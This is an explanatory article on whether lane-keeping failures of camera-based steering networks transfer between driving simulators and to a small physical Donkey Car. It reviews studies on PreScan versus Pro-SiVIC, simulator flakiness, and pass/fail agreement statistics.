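# Do lane-keeping failures transfer between simulators and to small physical cars?

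## What a lane-keeping test is and what it means for a failure to transfer

Lane keeping is the task of steering a car so that it stays in its lane. A steering network is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. Researchers test these networks mainly in driving simulators. They generate a road, let the network drive it, and record a failure if the car leaves the lane. But simulators only approximate roads, cameras and cars, so the same network on the same road may fail in one simulator and stay in its lane in another, or on a physical car. A failure transfers when it recurs in the other simulator or on the physical car. The more often failures transfer, the more an engineer can rely on simulated failures when deciding what to fix.

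### How a steering network learns

The most common network in this research is DAVE-2, which NVIDIA engineers developed in 2015 and 2016. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe how it is trained in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. A person drives while cameras behind the windshield film the road and a computer logs the steering. Each training example pairs one image with the steering command at that moment, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The command is zero for driving straight, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the mean squared difference between its commands and the recorded ones.

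NVIDIA's team had collected about 72 hours of driving data by March 2016. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames per second, and increased the proportion of curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight. The network is small, with about 250,000 parameters. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers detect visual patterns, and three fully connected layers turn those patterns into a steering value. The network is trained without labelled lane markings.

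Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain almost no images from a car that has strayed. A network trained only on these recordings lets the car drift slowly off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added off-centre images to the training data. Some came from two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, and the team produced others by warping the recorded pictures. They paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the same line of work, also describes pairing shifted images with corrective steering.

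In the testing literature, "DAVE-2" usually means the network design, not NVIDIA's trained network. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, for example, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used a DAVE-2 trained on more than 60,000 simulator images to imitate an automatic controller. They also describe it as having three convolutional and five fully connected layers, whereas NVIDIA's has five convolutional and three fully connected. Two studies of DAVE-2 may therefore have tested rather different networks.

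### Why the network has to drive

The quickest way to test a steering network is to show it recorded images and compare its commands with the correct ones, which requires no driving. Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), illustrate this model-level testing with a command of 0.23 where 0.25 was expected, an error of 0.02. Such tests leave out what makes steering hard, which is that each command changes the next image.

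Suppose that on a straight road the network always returns a curvature of 0.001 per metre instead of zero. That error looks negligible on recorded images, but a car steered by this output follows a circle of radius r = 1,000 metres. After s metres, it is about s²/(2r) from its line. At 70 metres the offset is 70²/2,000 = 2.45 metres, which is enough to leave most lanes. Whether the car actually drifts that far depends on whether the network corrects the offset or makes it worse once the view begins to shift. Images recorded from the middle of the lane cannot show which will happen.

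In a closed-loop test, the network's commands move the car and so determine the next image it receives. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA built an early version from recorded video. Their simulator took a frame, got a command from the network, computed where the car would now be, and warped the next frame to fit that position. Whenever the virtual car was more than one metre off centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The team counted six seconds for each intervention and called the remaining share of the time "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. The paper gives no simulated score, so we can't tell from it how well the simulator predicted performance on the road.

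### Test roads and cross-track error

Later simulators draw the whole scene, which lets researchers invent roads. Researchers usually place a handful of control points on a map and join them with a Catmull–Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point. Sorokin and colleagues encode a road as five angles and five segment lengths. Changing one angle by a few degrees gives a new road. Their program replaces any road that crosses itself, leaves the map or bends too sharply between segments.

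The car has to drive from one end of the road to the other without leaving its lane. The standard measure of performance is the cross-track error (XTE), the sideways distance between the car and the centre of its lane or track. Sorokin and colleagues use the largest XTE of the run. They count the run as a failure if it exceeds 2.2 metres, and they stop the simulation at 3 metres.

Researchers choose both that limit and the line from which they measure the distance. A car that strays 1.5 metres passes under the 2.2-metre rule but would have triggered an intervention in NVIDIA's simulator. The Donkey simulator, introduced in the next part, measures XTE from the centre of the rightmost lane on some tracks and from the centre of the whole track on others, so the same XTE can describe different positions on the road.

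The same test can also end differently from run to run in the same simulator, which software testers call flakiness. Before their main experiment, Sorokin and colleagues drove 16 fixed roads ten times each in every simulator. XTE varied by less than 0.7 metres and no run failed, which they reasonably took as a sign of a sound set-up. Still, even half that variation could change the verdict on a road where XTE usually peaks at 2 metres, without any change of simulator.

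### Three simulators and a small car

Three simulators carry much of the research on lane-keeping failures.

| Simulator | Physics | Engine | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity | rigid body | Unity | teaching an online course |
| Donkey | rigid body | Unity | virtual version of a small physical car |
| BeamNG | soft body | its own, descended from Torque3D | driving game, with a research edition |

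Udacity, an online education company, built its simulator so that students could record their own driving and train a network to copy it. It released the source code in February 2017. Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017) notes that the program needs Unity, a widely used game engine. The Donkey simulator also runs on Unity and uses its physics and graphics, according to the project's documentation, Donkeycar's *Donkey Simulator*.

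BeamNG is a soft-body simulator, so the body of a car can bend, whereas a rigid-body simulator treats it as a solid that cannot. BeamNG's *Soft-body Physics* describes the car as a mesh of nodes, which have mass, connected by beams, which behave as damped springs. Enough force bends or breaks a beam, which is how the game produces its crashes. Nothing crumples in a lane-keeping test, but the method may still matter there because the suspension and the steering rack are springs in the same mesh, so the car's response to a steering command depends on many connected parts.

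BeamNG's own statements contradict Sorokin and colleagues' description of its simulator as based on the Unreal game engine. In an early announcement, the company reported moving its physics code to the Torque3D engine. In a forum thread that warhammer (2018) opened as *Is the "Torque", or CryEngine3 engine, the best engine right now*, a member of the BeamNG team wrote that the company had split off its own version five years earlier and had since changed nearly everything in it. Current documentation for the research edition, BeamNG.tech, describes the physics engine as custom-built. The error does not affect the experimental results, but it would mislead anyone who tried to explain a disagreement between simulators by their engines. Udacity and Donkey share an engine, so they may share its quirks, and a failure in both is probably weaker confirmation than a failure in BeamNG and one of the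 other two.

The Donkey Car, the physical counterpart of the Donkey simulator, is a model car about one-sixteenth the size of a real one, with a camera and a small on-board computer. It is useful for research because the simulator can stand in for the hardware. The same commands collect data, train a network and let the network drive, whether the car is physical or simulated. The simulated car turns its wheels up to 16 degrees either way and sends back an image and its state about 20 times a second. An experimenter can set the virtual camera's position, field of view and lens distortion to imitate a particular physical camera.

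Researchers can let a model car fail because it hurts nobody when it leaves a track on the floor. But using one introduces a second gap, between the model and a full-size vehicle. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of research on how simulated tests relate to real ones, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution that a physical run on a scaled car does not by itself establish transfer to a full-size one.

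### One road, three simulators

Sorokin and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong on a 70-metre, two-lane road that curves right, left, then right again. The curvatures are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.08. Curvature is the reciprocal of the radius, so the first two bends have radii of only about 4 to 5 metres and the last about 12. The network has to stay in the right-hand lane throughout.

The same network drove this road in all three simulators. In Udacity the car stayed in its lane. In Donkey and BeamNG it left the lane but still reached the end of the road. If the 3-metre stopping rule applied here, the two failing cars must have left the lane only slightly, reaching a maximum of between 2.2 and 3 metres from the centre.

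It is unclear why the simulators disagreed. Sorokin and colleagues list flakiness, bugs, and poor synchronisation between the simulator and the test program as possible causes, but they treat the simulators as black boxes and do not trace the cause. They also observe that the Udacity car could not steer as sharply as the other two. Udacity was still the only simulator where the car passed, although one would expect its limited steering to make it fail on a road with such tight bends.

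The example also doesn't show which verdict is correct. That depends on which simulator or physical car is chosen as the reference platform, whose verdict is treated as the truth. If BeamNG is the reference, the failure in Donkey transfers and the pass in Udacity is a missed failure. If Udacity is the reference, the failures in Donkey and BeamNG are both false alarms.

### Reading transfer off a table

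Once there is a reference platform, each road has one of four outcomes.

| | Fails on the reference platform | Passes on the reference platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | the failure transfers | false alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | missed failure | pass on both |

A false alarm sends engineers looking for a defect that exists only in the simulator, while a missed failure leaves a real defect in place and gives engineers confidence that it isn't there.

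Summarizing the table by the share of roads on which the two platforms agree can be badly misleading when most roads fail, as often happens when the roads come from a program that searches for failures. The following figures are invented, and each set has 100 roads.

| | Set A: most roads fail | Set B: half the roads fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on both | 81 | 41 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Missed failures | 9 | 9 |
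| Pass on both | 1 | 41 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Simulated failures that recur | 81 of 90 (90%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Simulated passes that fail on the reference | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

Agreement is 82% in both sets, with the same number of errors of each kind. In set A, however, the simulated result doesn't help predict the reference result, because a road fails on the reference 90% of the time whether it failed or passed in simulation. The agreement is high only because nearly every road fails. Two platforms that each failed 90% of roads at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. In set B, a simulated failure raises the chance of a failure on the reference from 50% to 82%, and a simulated pass lowers it to 18%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for set A and 0.64 for set B.

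The share of simulated failures that recur is also not enough on its own. It is higher in set A, where the simulator is useless. It has to be compared with the overall failure rate on the reference, which can't be calculated from a study that re-runs only the failures it found. Such a study fills in only the top row of the table, so it can't measure missed failures. The validity rate that Sorokin and colleagues report for MultiSim, a method that searches for failures in several simulators at once, is a top-row figure.

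"False alarm rate" is also ambiguous, because people use it for two different fractions. In set A, 9 of the 90 simulated failures are false alarms, which is 10%. But only 10 roads pass on the reference, and the simulator fails 9 of them, which is 90%. A reader therefore has to check which denominator was used.

### Images, driving and verdicts

"Transfer" can mean that the simulated images match real camera images, that the car takes a similar path at a similar speed in both settings, or that the test has the same pass or fail result in both. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

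Under a 2.2-metre limit on XTE, a run that peaks at 2.1 metres passes and one that peaks at 2.3 metres fails, although the two drives are almost the same. Runs that peak at 0.2 and 2.0 metres both pass despite differing far more. A simulated road can look like a cartoon and still show the lane edges where the network has learned to find them, in which case the steering may hardly change. Even perfect images can't correct for a physical car that responds to a command a tenth of a second later than the simulated one. Lambertenghi and colleagues also argue that, in automated driving generally, better images can leave behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict in a test that is close to the limit.

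Their survey, from October 2026, is the broadest so far of how researchers handle this. It covers 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical one. Lambertenghi and colleagues split each experiment into six components instead of labelling the whole experiment as simulated or real. In a lane-keeping test, the scenario is the road and the light, and the actors are other road users, usually absent. Perception is the camera image. Localization is the estimate of where the car is, which is available directly in a simulator but has to be measured on a physical track. Actuation covers steering, throttle and the motion of the vehicle, and the last component is the computer and software that run the network. Each component can be simulated or real independently of the rest, so a physical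 car can drive on simulated images.

Of the 235 studies, 84 deal with perception alone and 21 with actuation alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the studies' measurements into four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use measures from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. The survey did not record whether those 61 studies traced a difference in images through to a difference in driving and then to a changed verdict. Only eight studies measure the verdict itself, with a pass/fail rate or a disengagement rate (how often a human has to take over).

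Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs, published with the full pass/fail table and separate results for tests close to the limit. Very little such data exists for small cars. Nine of the 235 studies used a small-scale vehicle or robot, and only one of those nine is among the eight that report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

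## The same tests in two industrial simulators: PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

One of the earliest controlled comparisons of two driving simulators tested pedestrian detection, not lane keeping. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) generated 400 tests in each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and ran each set in the other simulator. The title uses "digital twins" loosely to mean any driving simulator. They kept the system under test and the scene as constant as they could. They also re-ran the passing tests as well as the failing ones, so their results fill in both rows of the pass/fail table.

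### The system and the test

The system, PeVi, is an industrial product that uses a camera to warn drivers about people or animals ahead, especially in bad weather or poor light. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested it in PreScan in 2016 (*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*), and the later study replicated that work.

A sensor tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision, the time until impact if the car and the object keep their current velocities. PeVi checks whether an object is inside or within 0.2 metres of a rectangular warning area in front of the car, and whether the time to collision is below a threshold. If both are true, the camera software determines whether the object is a pedestrian, and PeVi warns the driver if it is.

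PeVi does not brake or steer, so it never changes the car's path, as a steering network would in a closed-loop test. If the car and the pedestrian move differently in the two simulators, the cause must be the simulators or the way the researchers set them up.

In every test, a car drives down a straight street while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define the test.

| Parameter | Range |
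|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 1 to 25 m/s (3.6 to 90 km/h) |
| Pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car | 20 to 85 m |
| Pedestrian's starting distance to the side | 2 to 15 m |
| Direction in which the pedestrian moves | 40° to 160° |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 to 5 m/s |

### Searching for near misses

Borg and colleagues searched for dangerous combinations of these numbers with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of ten tests, picks the better ones as parents, mixes their values to produce new tests, and randomly shifts some of the results. It tries to minimise three quantities, each measured at its lowest point during the run:

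- the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area
- the time to collision

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had decided against adding these objectives into one score, partly because distance and time are different quantities and partly because engineers want to see several kinds of dangerous situation. NSGA-II instead searches for tests in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Each search ran for 150 minutes and returned ten tests, so 40 searches in each simulator produced the 400 tests.

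In this study, a test is critical if the car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian or the time to collision falls to 0.5 seconds or less. A safety violation, the equivalent of a failure, is a critical test in which PeVi does not detect the pedestrian. All 800 tests were critical in the simulator that generated them, so even the tests that passed there were collisions or near misses in which PeVi detected the pedestrian.

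### Carrying a test across

Moving the set-up from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit. Borg and colleagues reused PeVi without modification and configured the sensors as similarly as they could. They built a bare street in PreScan, without buildings or pedestrian shadows, and chose a similar straight road from Pro-SiVIC's standard scenes. A program converted each test's coordinates, angles and units.

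Some differences between the two simulated scenes remained. The PreScan pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian is a woman in different clothes who pumps her arms like a sprinter. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains hide the horizon, and the road has a narrow dirt shoulder that the PreScan road lacks.

The simulators also differed in how they timed data exchange with PeVi. PeVi runs in Simulink, a modelling program that PreScan uses internally, so PreScan and PeVi exchange data synchronously. Pro-SiVIC sends a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi is ready, and PeVi missed about one message in five. To compensate, Borg and colleagues ran every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most frequent result.

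### Similar totals, different failures

The two searches found similar numbers of safety violations. PreScan produced 229 in 400 tests, and Pro-SiVIC produced 236. These totals alone are not enough to conclude that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

But the violations had different patterns. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations occurred when the car was travelling faster than about 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the best predictor of a violation was a pedestrian moving faster than 1.17 m/s at an angle of more than about 100°. The only pattern the simulators shared was that PeVi failed in every test at 72 km/h or more. An engineer would probably have investigated the car's speed first when using PreScan, but the pedestrian's direction first when using Pro-SiVIC.

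Re-running the tests in the other simulator showed how many individual results carried over.

| | PreScan tests re-run in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC tests re-run in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations in the original simulator** | **229** | **236** |
| Violation recurred | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| **Passes in the original simulator** | **171** | **164** |
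| Became a violation | 38 | 0 |
| Still critical, and PeVi still detected the pedestrian | 114 | 64 |
| No longer critical | 19 | 100 |

For the tests generated with PreScan, the PreScan verdict barely predicted the Pro-SiVIC verdict. Of the tests that produced violations in PreScan, 34% also did so in Pro-SiVIC, but so did 22% of the tests that passed in PreScan. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, works out at 0.11 for these tests and 0.88 for the tests generated with Pro-SiVIC. Agreement between the two simulators therefore depends on which one generated the tests, so a recurrence rate from one set of tests can't be treated as a fixed property of the pair.

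Borg and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry, but their counts narrow down where it arises. Of the tests that stopped being critical, most of the 125 moved from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC had been violations, while most of the 124 moved the other way had been passes. Among tests that stayed critical, PeVi's detection result changed in 83 of the 275 moved from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC and in none of the 276 moved the other way.

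The table also shows that in 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough for the test to count as critical. Those 106 cases therefore provide little evidence about PeVi's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

### How the movements differed

Borg and colleagues used the three minimum values that guided the search to compare movement in the two simulators. When they ran the Pro-SiVIC tests in PreScan, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian usually changed by less than 4 metres, but it changed by 5 metres or more in 59 of the 400 tests. When they ran the PreScan tests in Pro-SiVIC, it changed by at least 4 metres in 62 tests. They describe this measure as largely consistent, with a few outliers. That seems generous, because the limit for a near miss is 1 metre and a change of 3 metres can turn a collision into a comfortable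 pass.

The larger gaps are also hard to explain by a slight delay. The 2016 study assumed constant speeds, and even the fastest pedestrian in these tests takes a full second to cover 5 metres. A gap of that size suggests a substantial difference in timing, a different path, or perhaps a mistake in converting the test.

The distance to the warning area was more stable, changing by no more than about 1 metre in 87% to 88% of tests. Time to collision was the least stable. It changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the Pro-SiVIC tests and by at least that much in 118 of the PreScan tests. Many of these jumps come from how PeVi records the value. It enters 4 seconds whenever the sensor misses the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away, so the sensor can cause a large jump even when the movement is the same.

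### Explanations and advice

Borg and colleagues suggest that the simulators model the motion of cars and pedestrians differently and have different ready-made sensors. PreScan concentrates on mechanics and Pro-SiVIC on accurate sensors. PeVi's own implementation may also contribute to the different results. The study did not swap these parts one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The pedestrians' clothes and arm movements also differed, which could have affected detection.

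They advise engineers to use more than one simulator and to rely mainly on results that hold in several. They argue that if a result does not carry over to a second simulator, expecting it to carry over to the real world is overly optimistic. They also recommend search objectives that depend less on sensor models. They expect the two simulators would agree more often if time to collision were dropped as an objective, but they did not test this.

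It is sensible to investigate the failures that recurred in Pro-SiVIC first, but not to discard the rest, because the study had no physical tests to serve as a reference. The 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, two-thirds of those the search found, could be false alarms in PreScan or real failures that Pro-SiVIC missed.

### When a simulator disagrees with itself

Comparing two simulators requires a control for flakiness, because some apparent disagreements between them would also have appeared between two runs in the same simulator. Borg and colleagues used 20 repetitions to deal with lost messages, but they do not report how often the repetitions disagreed. All the detection changes went in the same direction, which suggests that random variation was not the main problem, but this doesn't provide a same-simulator baseline for the 34%.

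The share of tests whose verdict changes when they are repeated varies widely. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) covers five set-ups in BeamNG and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with each test run ten times. With BeamNG's built-in driver alone on a single-lane road, the verdict changed at least once in 9 of 1,000 tests. With the same driver in a small town with other traffic, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 669 of 1,000 tests and the verdict on distance from other vehicles in 744. Lane keeping on an empty road is therefore the mildest case, but a built-in driver may be steadier than a steering network. In CARLA, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 40 of 100 tests of Transfuser, a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, and in 12 of 1,000 tests of Pylot, which splits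 the work among several modules. Amini and colleagues think that small differences between images affect the single network more. DAVE-2 has the same end-to-end design.

One reason for this variation is that many simulators run on game engines, whose designers put performance ahead of exact repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) note in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that such engines are seldom deterministic, meaning that the same starting conditions and events need not give the same result. The amount of variation differs greatly between simulators. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the number of rule violations changed over ten runs in 96 of 220 CARLA tests, but in only 3 of 1,000 tests in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator.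 They used different driving systems and tests in the two simulators, which may explain part of the difference.

Repeated runs can separate this variation from real disagreement. Suppose that two invented simulators, A and B, run the same 100 roads.

| Number of roads | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | Expected disagreements: one run in A, one in B | Expected disagreements: two runs in A |
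|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| **100** | | | **15** | **5** |

When each road is run once in each simulator, the results from A and B differ on about 15 roads. Running every road in A again changes the result on about 5, and the same would happen in B, so only about 10 of the 15 differences come from the change of simulator. Running each road ten times in each simulator would identify those roads, because they fail every time in A and never in B.

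The same correction works for any failure rates. If a road fails with probability p in A and q in B, one run in each simulator will give different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The probability that two runs in the same simulator differ, averaged over A and B, is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting that average from the first probability leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the road is equally likely to fail in both.

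Recurrence rates should also be compared with a baseline. In this example, A's first run produces about 45 failures. About 72% of them would recur in B, but only 94% would recur in a second run of A, so the 72% should be compared with 94% rather than 100%.

Ten runs still leave some uncertainty. A road with a true failure rate of 50% will fail between two and eight times out of ten about 98% of the time, so seven failures in A and four in B would be weak evidence of a real difference. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 tests ten times each before the main experiment. Sorokin and colleagues re-ran only their failures, five times each. This takes fewer runs but misses borderline roads that happened to pass the first time.

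## A Donkey Car on a real track and in its digital twin

The comparison of PreScan with Pro-SiVIC included no physical runs, so it could not show which simulator was right. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested lane keeping with a physical 1:16 Donkey Car on a floor track and a simulated one on a virtual copy of that track. They disturbed the camera images in the same ways in both settings and ran every test in both, whatever its result in simulation.

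### The track and its copy

The track is 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. A car going clockwise meets three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The researchers imported a high-resolution picture of the real track into a new Unity scene, which preserved its shape, colours and size relative to the car. The result is a digital twin, a simulator built to replicate one particular vehicle and its surroundings.

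They then matched the two cars. They gave the virtual camera the same height, 160-degree field of view and focal length as the real one, and set it to take 21 images per second. They calibrated the physical steering motor so that the largest command turned the wheels 25 degrees, as in the simulation. A fixed throttle gave a top speed of about 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, a lap takes about 8 seconds and the car moves almost 7 centimetres between images.

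The car had to follow the middle line of the two-lane track, as if the track were one wide lane. Stocco and colleagues measured XTE on a scale where 0 is the middle line and 2 and −2 are the edge lines. They counted a run as a failure once XTE went beyond 2.22 in either direction. One unit is about 12 centimetres, so this limit is about 26 centimetres, or half the width of the track, while the similar-looking limit of Sorokin and colleagues is 2.2 metres.

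### Three designs, six networks

The study covers three network designs. DAVE-2 and Epoch are convolutional networks, and Chauffeur adds a recurrent network that combines features from the previous 100 images. At 21 images per second, those images cover almost five seconds of driving, or more than half a lap.

The researchers drove 30 laps by hand in the simulator and 30 on the real track, then trained each design separately on each set of laps, which produced six networks. The simulated and physical cars' DAVE-2 networks had the same layers but different weights. In the 2026 lecture slides, Stocco describes the comparison as one architecture in two worlds, which is more accurate than the paper's description of a physical car "equipped with the same model".

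A network trained only on simulated images may steer badly on the real track because the real images look unfamiliar, and the study would then have measured little besides that effect. Training separate networks for the real and simulated cars avoids this problem, but it means that any difference between the cars could come from the networks as well as from the simulator.

### Working out where the physical car is

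To measure XTE in simulation, Stocco and colleagues placed 22 waypoints along the middle of the track, and the simulator computed the car's distance from the line between the nearest two. The physical Donkey Car records only images, steering and throttle, so they trained another neural network to estimate XTE from the camera image.

Such an estimator needs thousands of images with known positions. The simulator supplies these automatically, but an estimator that has learned from simulated images may not work on real ones. The researchers dealt with this by using CycleGAN, a generative model that translates images from one collection into the style of another. (Later studies have tried other translators.)

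CycleGAN trains two translator networks, which here make simulated images look real and real images look simulated. Two other networks learn to distinguish translated images from genuine ones, and the translators learn to produce images that these networks misclassify. Training also penalises the translators if an image that passes through both of them comes back changed. This penalty encourages them to change the appearance of the scene but keep its layout, including the position of the lane lines. The method needs no matched pairs of images, so nobody has to photograph the real track from the same positions as the simulated one.

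The researchers trained CycleGAN, a generative model, on 5,361 simulated and 6,639 real images. They then drove the simulated car around the track five times, holding it at a different XTE on each lap (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2). CycleGAN translated the 5,362 images from those laps into pseudo-real images, which resemble real camera images. Each image kept the XTE that the simulator had recorded for it, and the estimator learned to predict that value from the image.

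To check the estimator, the researchers moved the physical car by hand along the same five lines and recorded 6,638 images. The estimates were off by 2.34 centimetres on average, about 4% of the track's width. This may slightly understate the error, because the car wasn't driving and CycleGAN may have trained on the same real images, though without their labels. The number of images in the two sets is very close.

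An error of that size matters little when comparing whole paths, but it matters more when deciding whether a car passed or failed. The failure limit is only about 2.6 centimetres outside the edge line, which is less than the average error of 2.98 centimetres on the outer line. The estimator was also trained without any images from beyond the edge, so it had to extrapolate at the point where a pass becomes a failure. A car that leaves the track and never returns has clearly failed, but the estimator could easily miss a brief exit or report one that didn't happen.

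### The steering matched but the paths did not

Before altering any images, Stocco and colleagues let each of the six networks drive 50 laps on its own track, and none left the track. They then compared steering, XTE and uncertainty between the simulated and physical laps.

They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, usually only during training. If it stays on while the car drives, the same image gives a slightly different steering command each time it goes through the network. The variance of those commands is the measure of uncertainty. The researchers used 64 passes per image in the simulator and 16 on the car, where computing time was limited. Fewer passes make the estimate noisier but shouldn't make it systematically higher.

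The table gives the size of each difference between simulation and the physical car. The differences in XTE and uncertainty were statistically significant for all three designs.

| | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering commands | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| XTE | small | large | negligible |
| Uncertainty (higher on the physical car) | negligible | small | large |

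It isn't surprising that the distributions of steering commands matched, because both cars completed the same bends and so had to spend similar amounts of time steering left, right and straight ahead. A car's path also depends on the order of the commands, which a distribution doesn't include. Suppose a car drives one metre on a straight, turning left for half the distance and right for the other half, always with a turning radius of one metre. If it turns left for 50 centimetres and then right for 50, it ends up about 24 centimetres to the left, almost at the failure limit. If it switches direction with every new image, it drifts only about 3 centimetres, even though the distribution of steering commands is the same.

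Stocco and colleagues found that the physical cars took less smooth paths than the simulated ones, with sharper angles and more frequent corrections. They suggest this is because real images are noisier and the physical car takes time to respond to a command, a delay the simulator lacks. In a tenth of a second, the car could travel up to 14 centimetres before its wheels turned, so the delay is a plausible explanation on such a small track.

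They also suggest that the networks' higher uncertainty helps explain the different paths, but the effect sizes don't fit that very well. Epoch had the largest rise in uncertainty and a negligible difference in XTE, while Chauffeur had the largest difference in XTE and only a small rise in uncertainty. With three designs this is weak evidence either way, but it gives no reason to use uncertainty to predict how far the path will change.

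The comparison does show that steering commands alone are a poor test of transfer. The researchers point out that if they had looked only at those commands, they would have concluded that the driving matched. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) later reported a related problem in a full-size Volkswagen Passat steered by a network modelled on DAVE-2. The team digitally altered the network's live camera images. Some alterations that had caused only small average errors on recorded images made the car steer unstably or fail on the road.

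### Disturbing the images

All six networks could drive their track, so the researchers needed harder conditions to produce failures. They altered each camera image in software before the network received it. In a fog test, for example, the physical car drove through a clear room while its network received foggy images.

The researchers used 19 standard corruptions, each at five strengths, in five classes: noise, blur, weather, luminance (such as brightness and contrast) and reduced resolution. With three network designs, this gave 285 settings. They ran each setting for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track.

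They also used an adversarial attack, a small change to the image that is designed to make a network fail. Their attack adds the same pattern to every image. *UniAda* (2026), a later paper on attacks against driving networks, calls such a pattern universal because it has to work on almost any image the network receives, whereas other attacks compute a new pattern for each image.

The pattern comes from a linear approximation of the network. If f(x) is the steering command for image x and g is its gradient with respect to the pixels, then adding a small pattern δ changes the command to roughly f(x) + g·δ. The smallest pattern that brings the command to zero is −f(x)g/‖g‖², and a slightly larger one reverses the steering direction. The attack uses the network's training images to find a single pattern that reverses the steering across many views of the track.

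The researchers applied the pattern for the whole lap in either direction, or only near one of the four bends. They used each of these six versions at normal and double strength, which gave 12 settings per design and 36 in all. They ran each of the study's 321 settings for one lap in each environment, for a total of 642 runs.

On each lap, the car either stayed on the track, left it and recovered, or left it and did not recover. Stocco and colleagues turned these outcomes into a severity score that also reflects how early the failure occurred. They divided the track into five sectors, numbered 0 to 4 from the start.

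| Outcome | Severity score | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 0 | 0 |
| Left the track and recovered | 1 + (5 − sector) | 2 to 6 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 10 + (5 − sector) | 11 to 15 |

### More severe failures, but hardly more of them

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corrupted images cause more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in simulation. Their counts support the claim about severity much better than the claim about frequency. The totals across the three designs are as follows.

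| Corruption class | Settings | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Luminance | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| **All** | **285** | **197 (69%)** | **206 (72%)** |

The overall totals differ by nine failures across 285 settings. Blur and luminance caused more failures on the physical car than in simulation, and the other three classes caused slightly fewer. Epoch as a whole failed in 72 settings on the car and 77 in simulation.

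Severity changed far more. The car left the track and did not recover in 191 laps on the real track, up from 152 in simulation, while the laps in which it left and recovered fell from 45 to 15. Average severity was 37% higher on the physical car for DAVE-2, 29% for Chauffeur and 2% for Epoch. A small car with a slow steering response may be less able to return to the track after leaving it. The position estimator could also have missed some brief exits from which the car recovered.

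The results for blur and luminance are harder to explain. The same corruption setting may remove more useful detail from a real image than from a simulated one, because a moving camera already blurs its pictures a little and the light in a room is uneven. The study did not test this.

### Severity scores and verdicts

In the study's main result, severity was equal in the physical and simulated runs for 165 of the 285 corruption settings (58%), worse on the physical car for 76 (27%) and worse in simulation for 44 (15%). Stocco's slides present the same percentages under the labels "sim to real", "real only" and "sim only".

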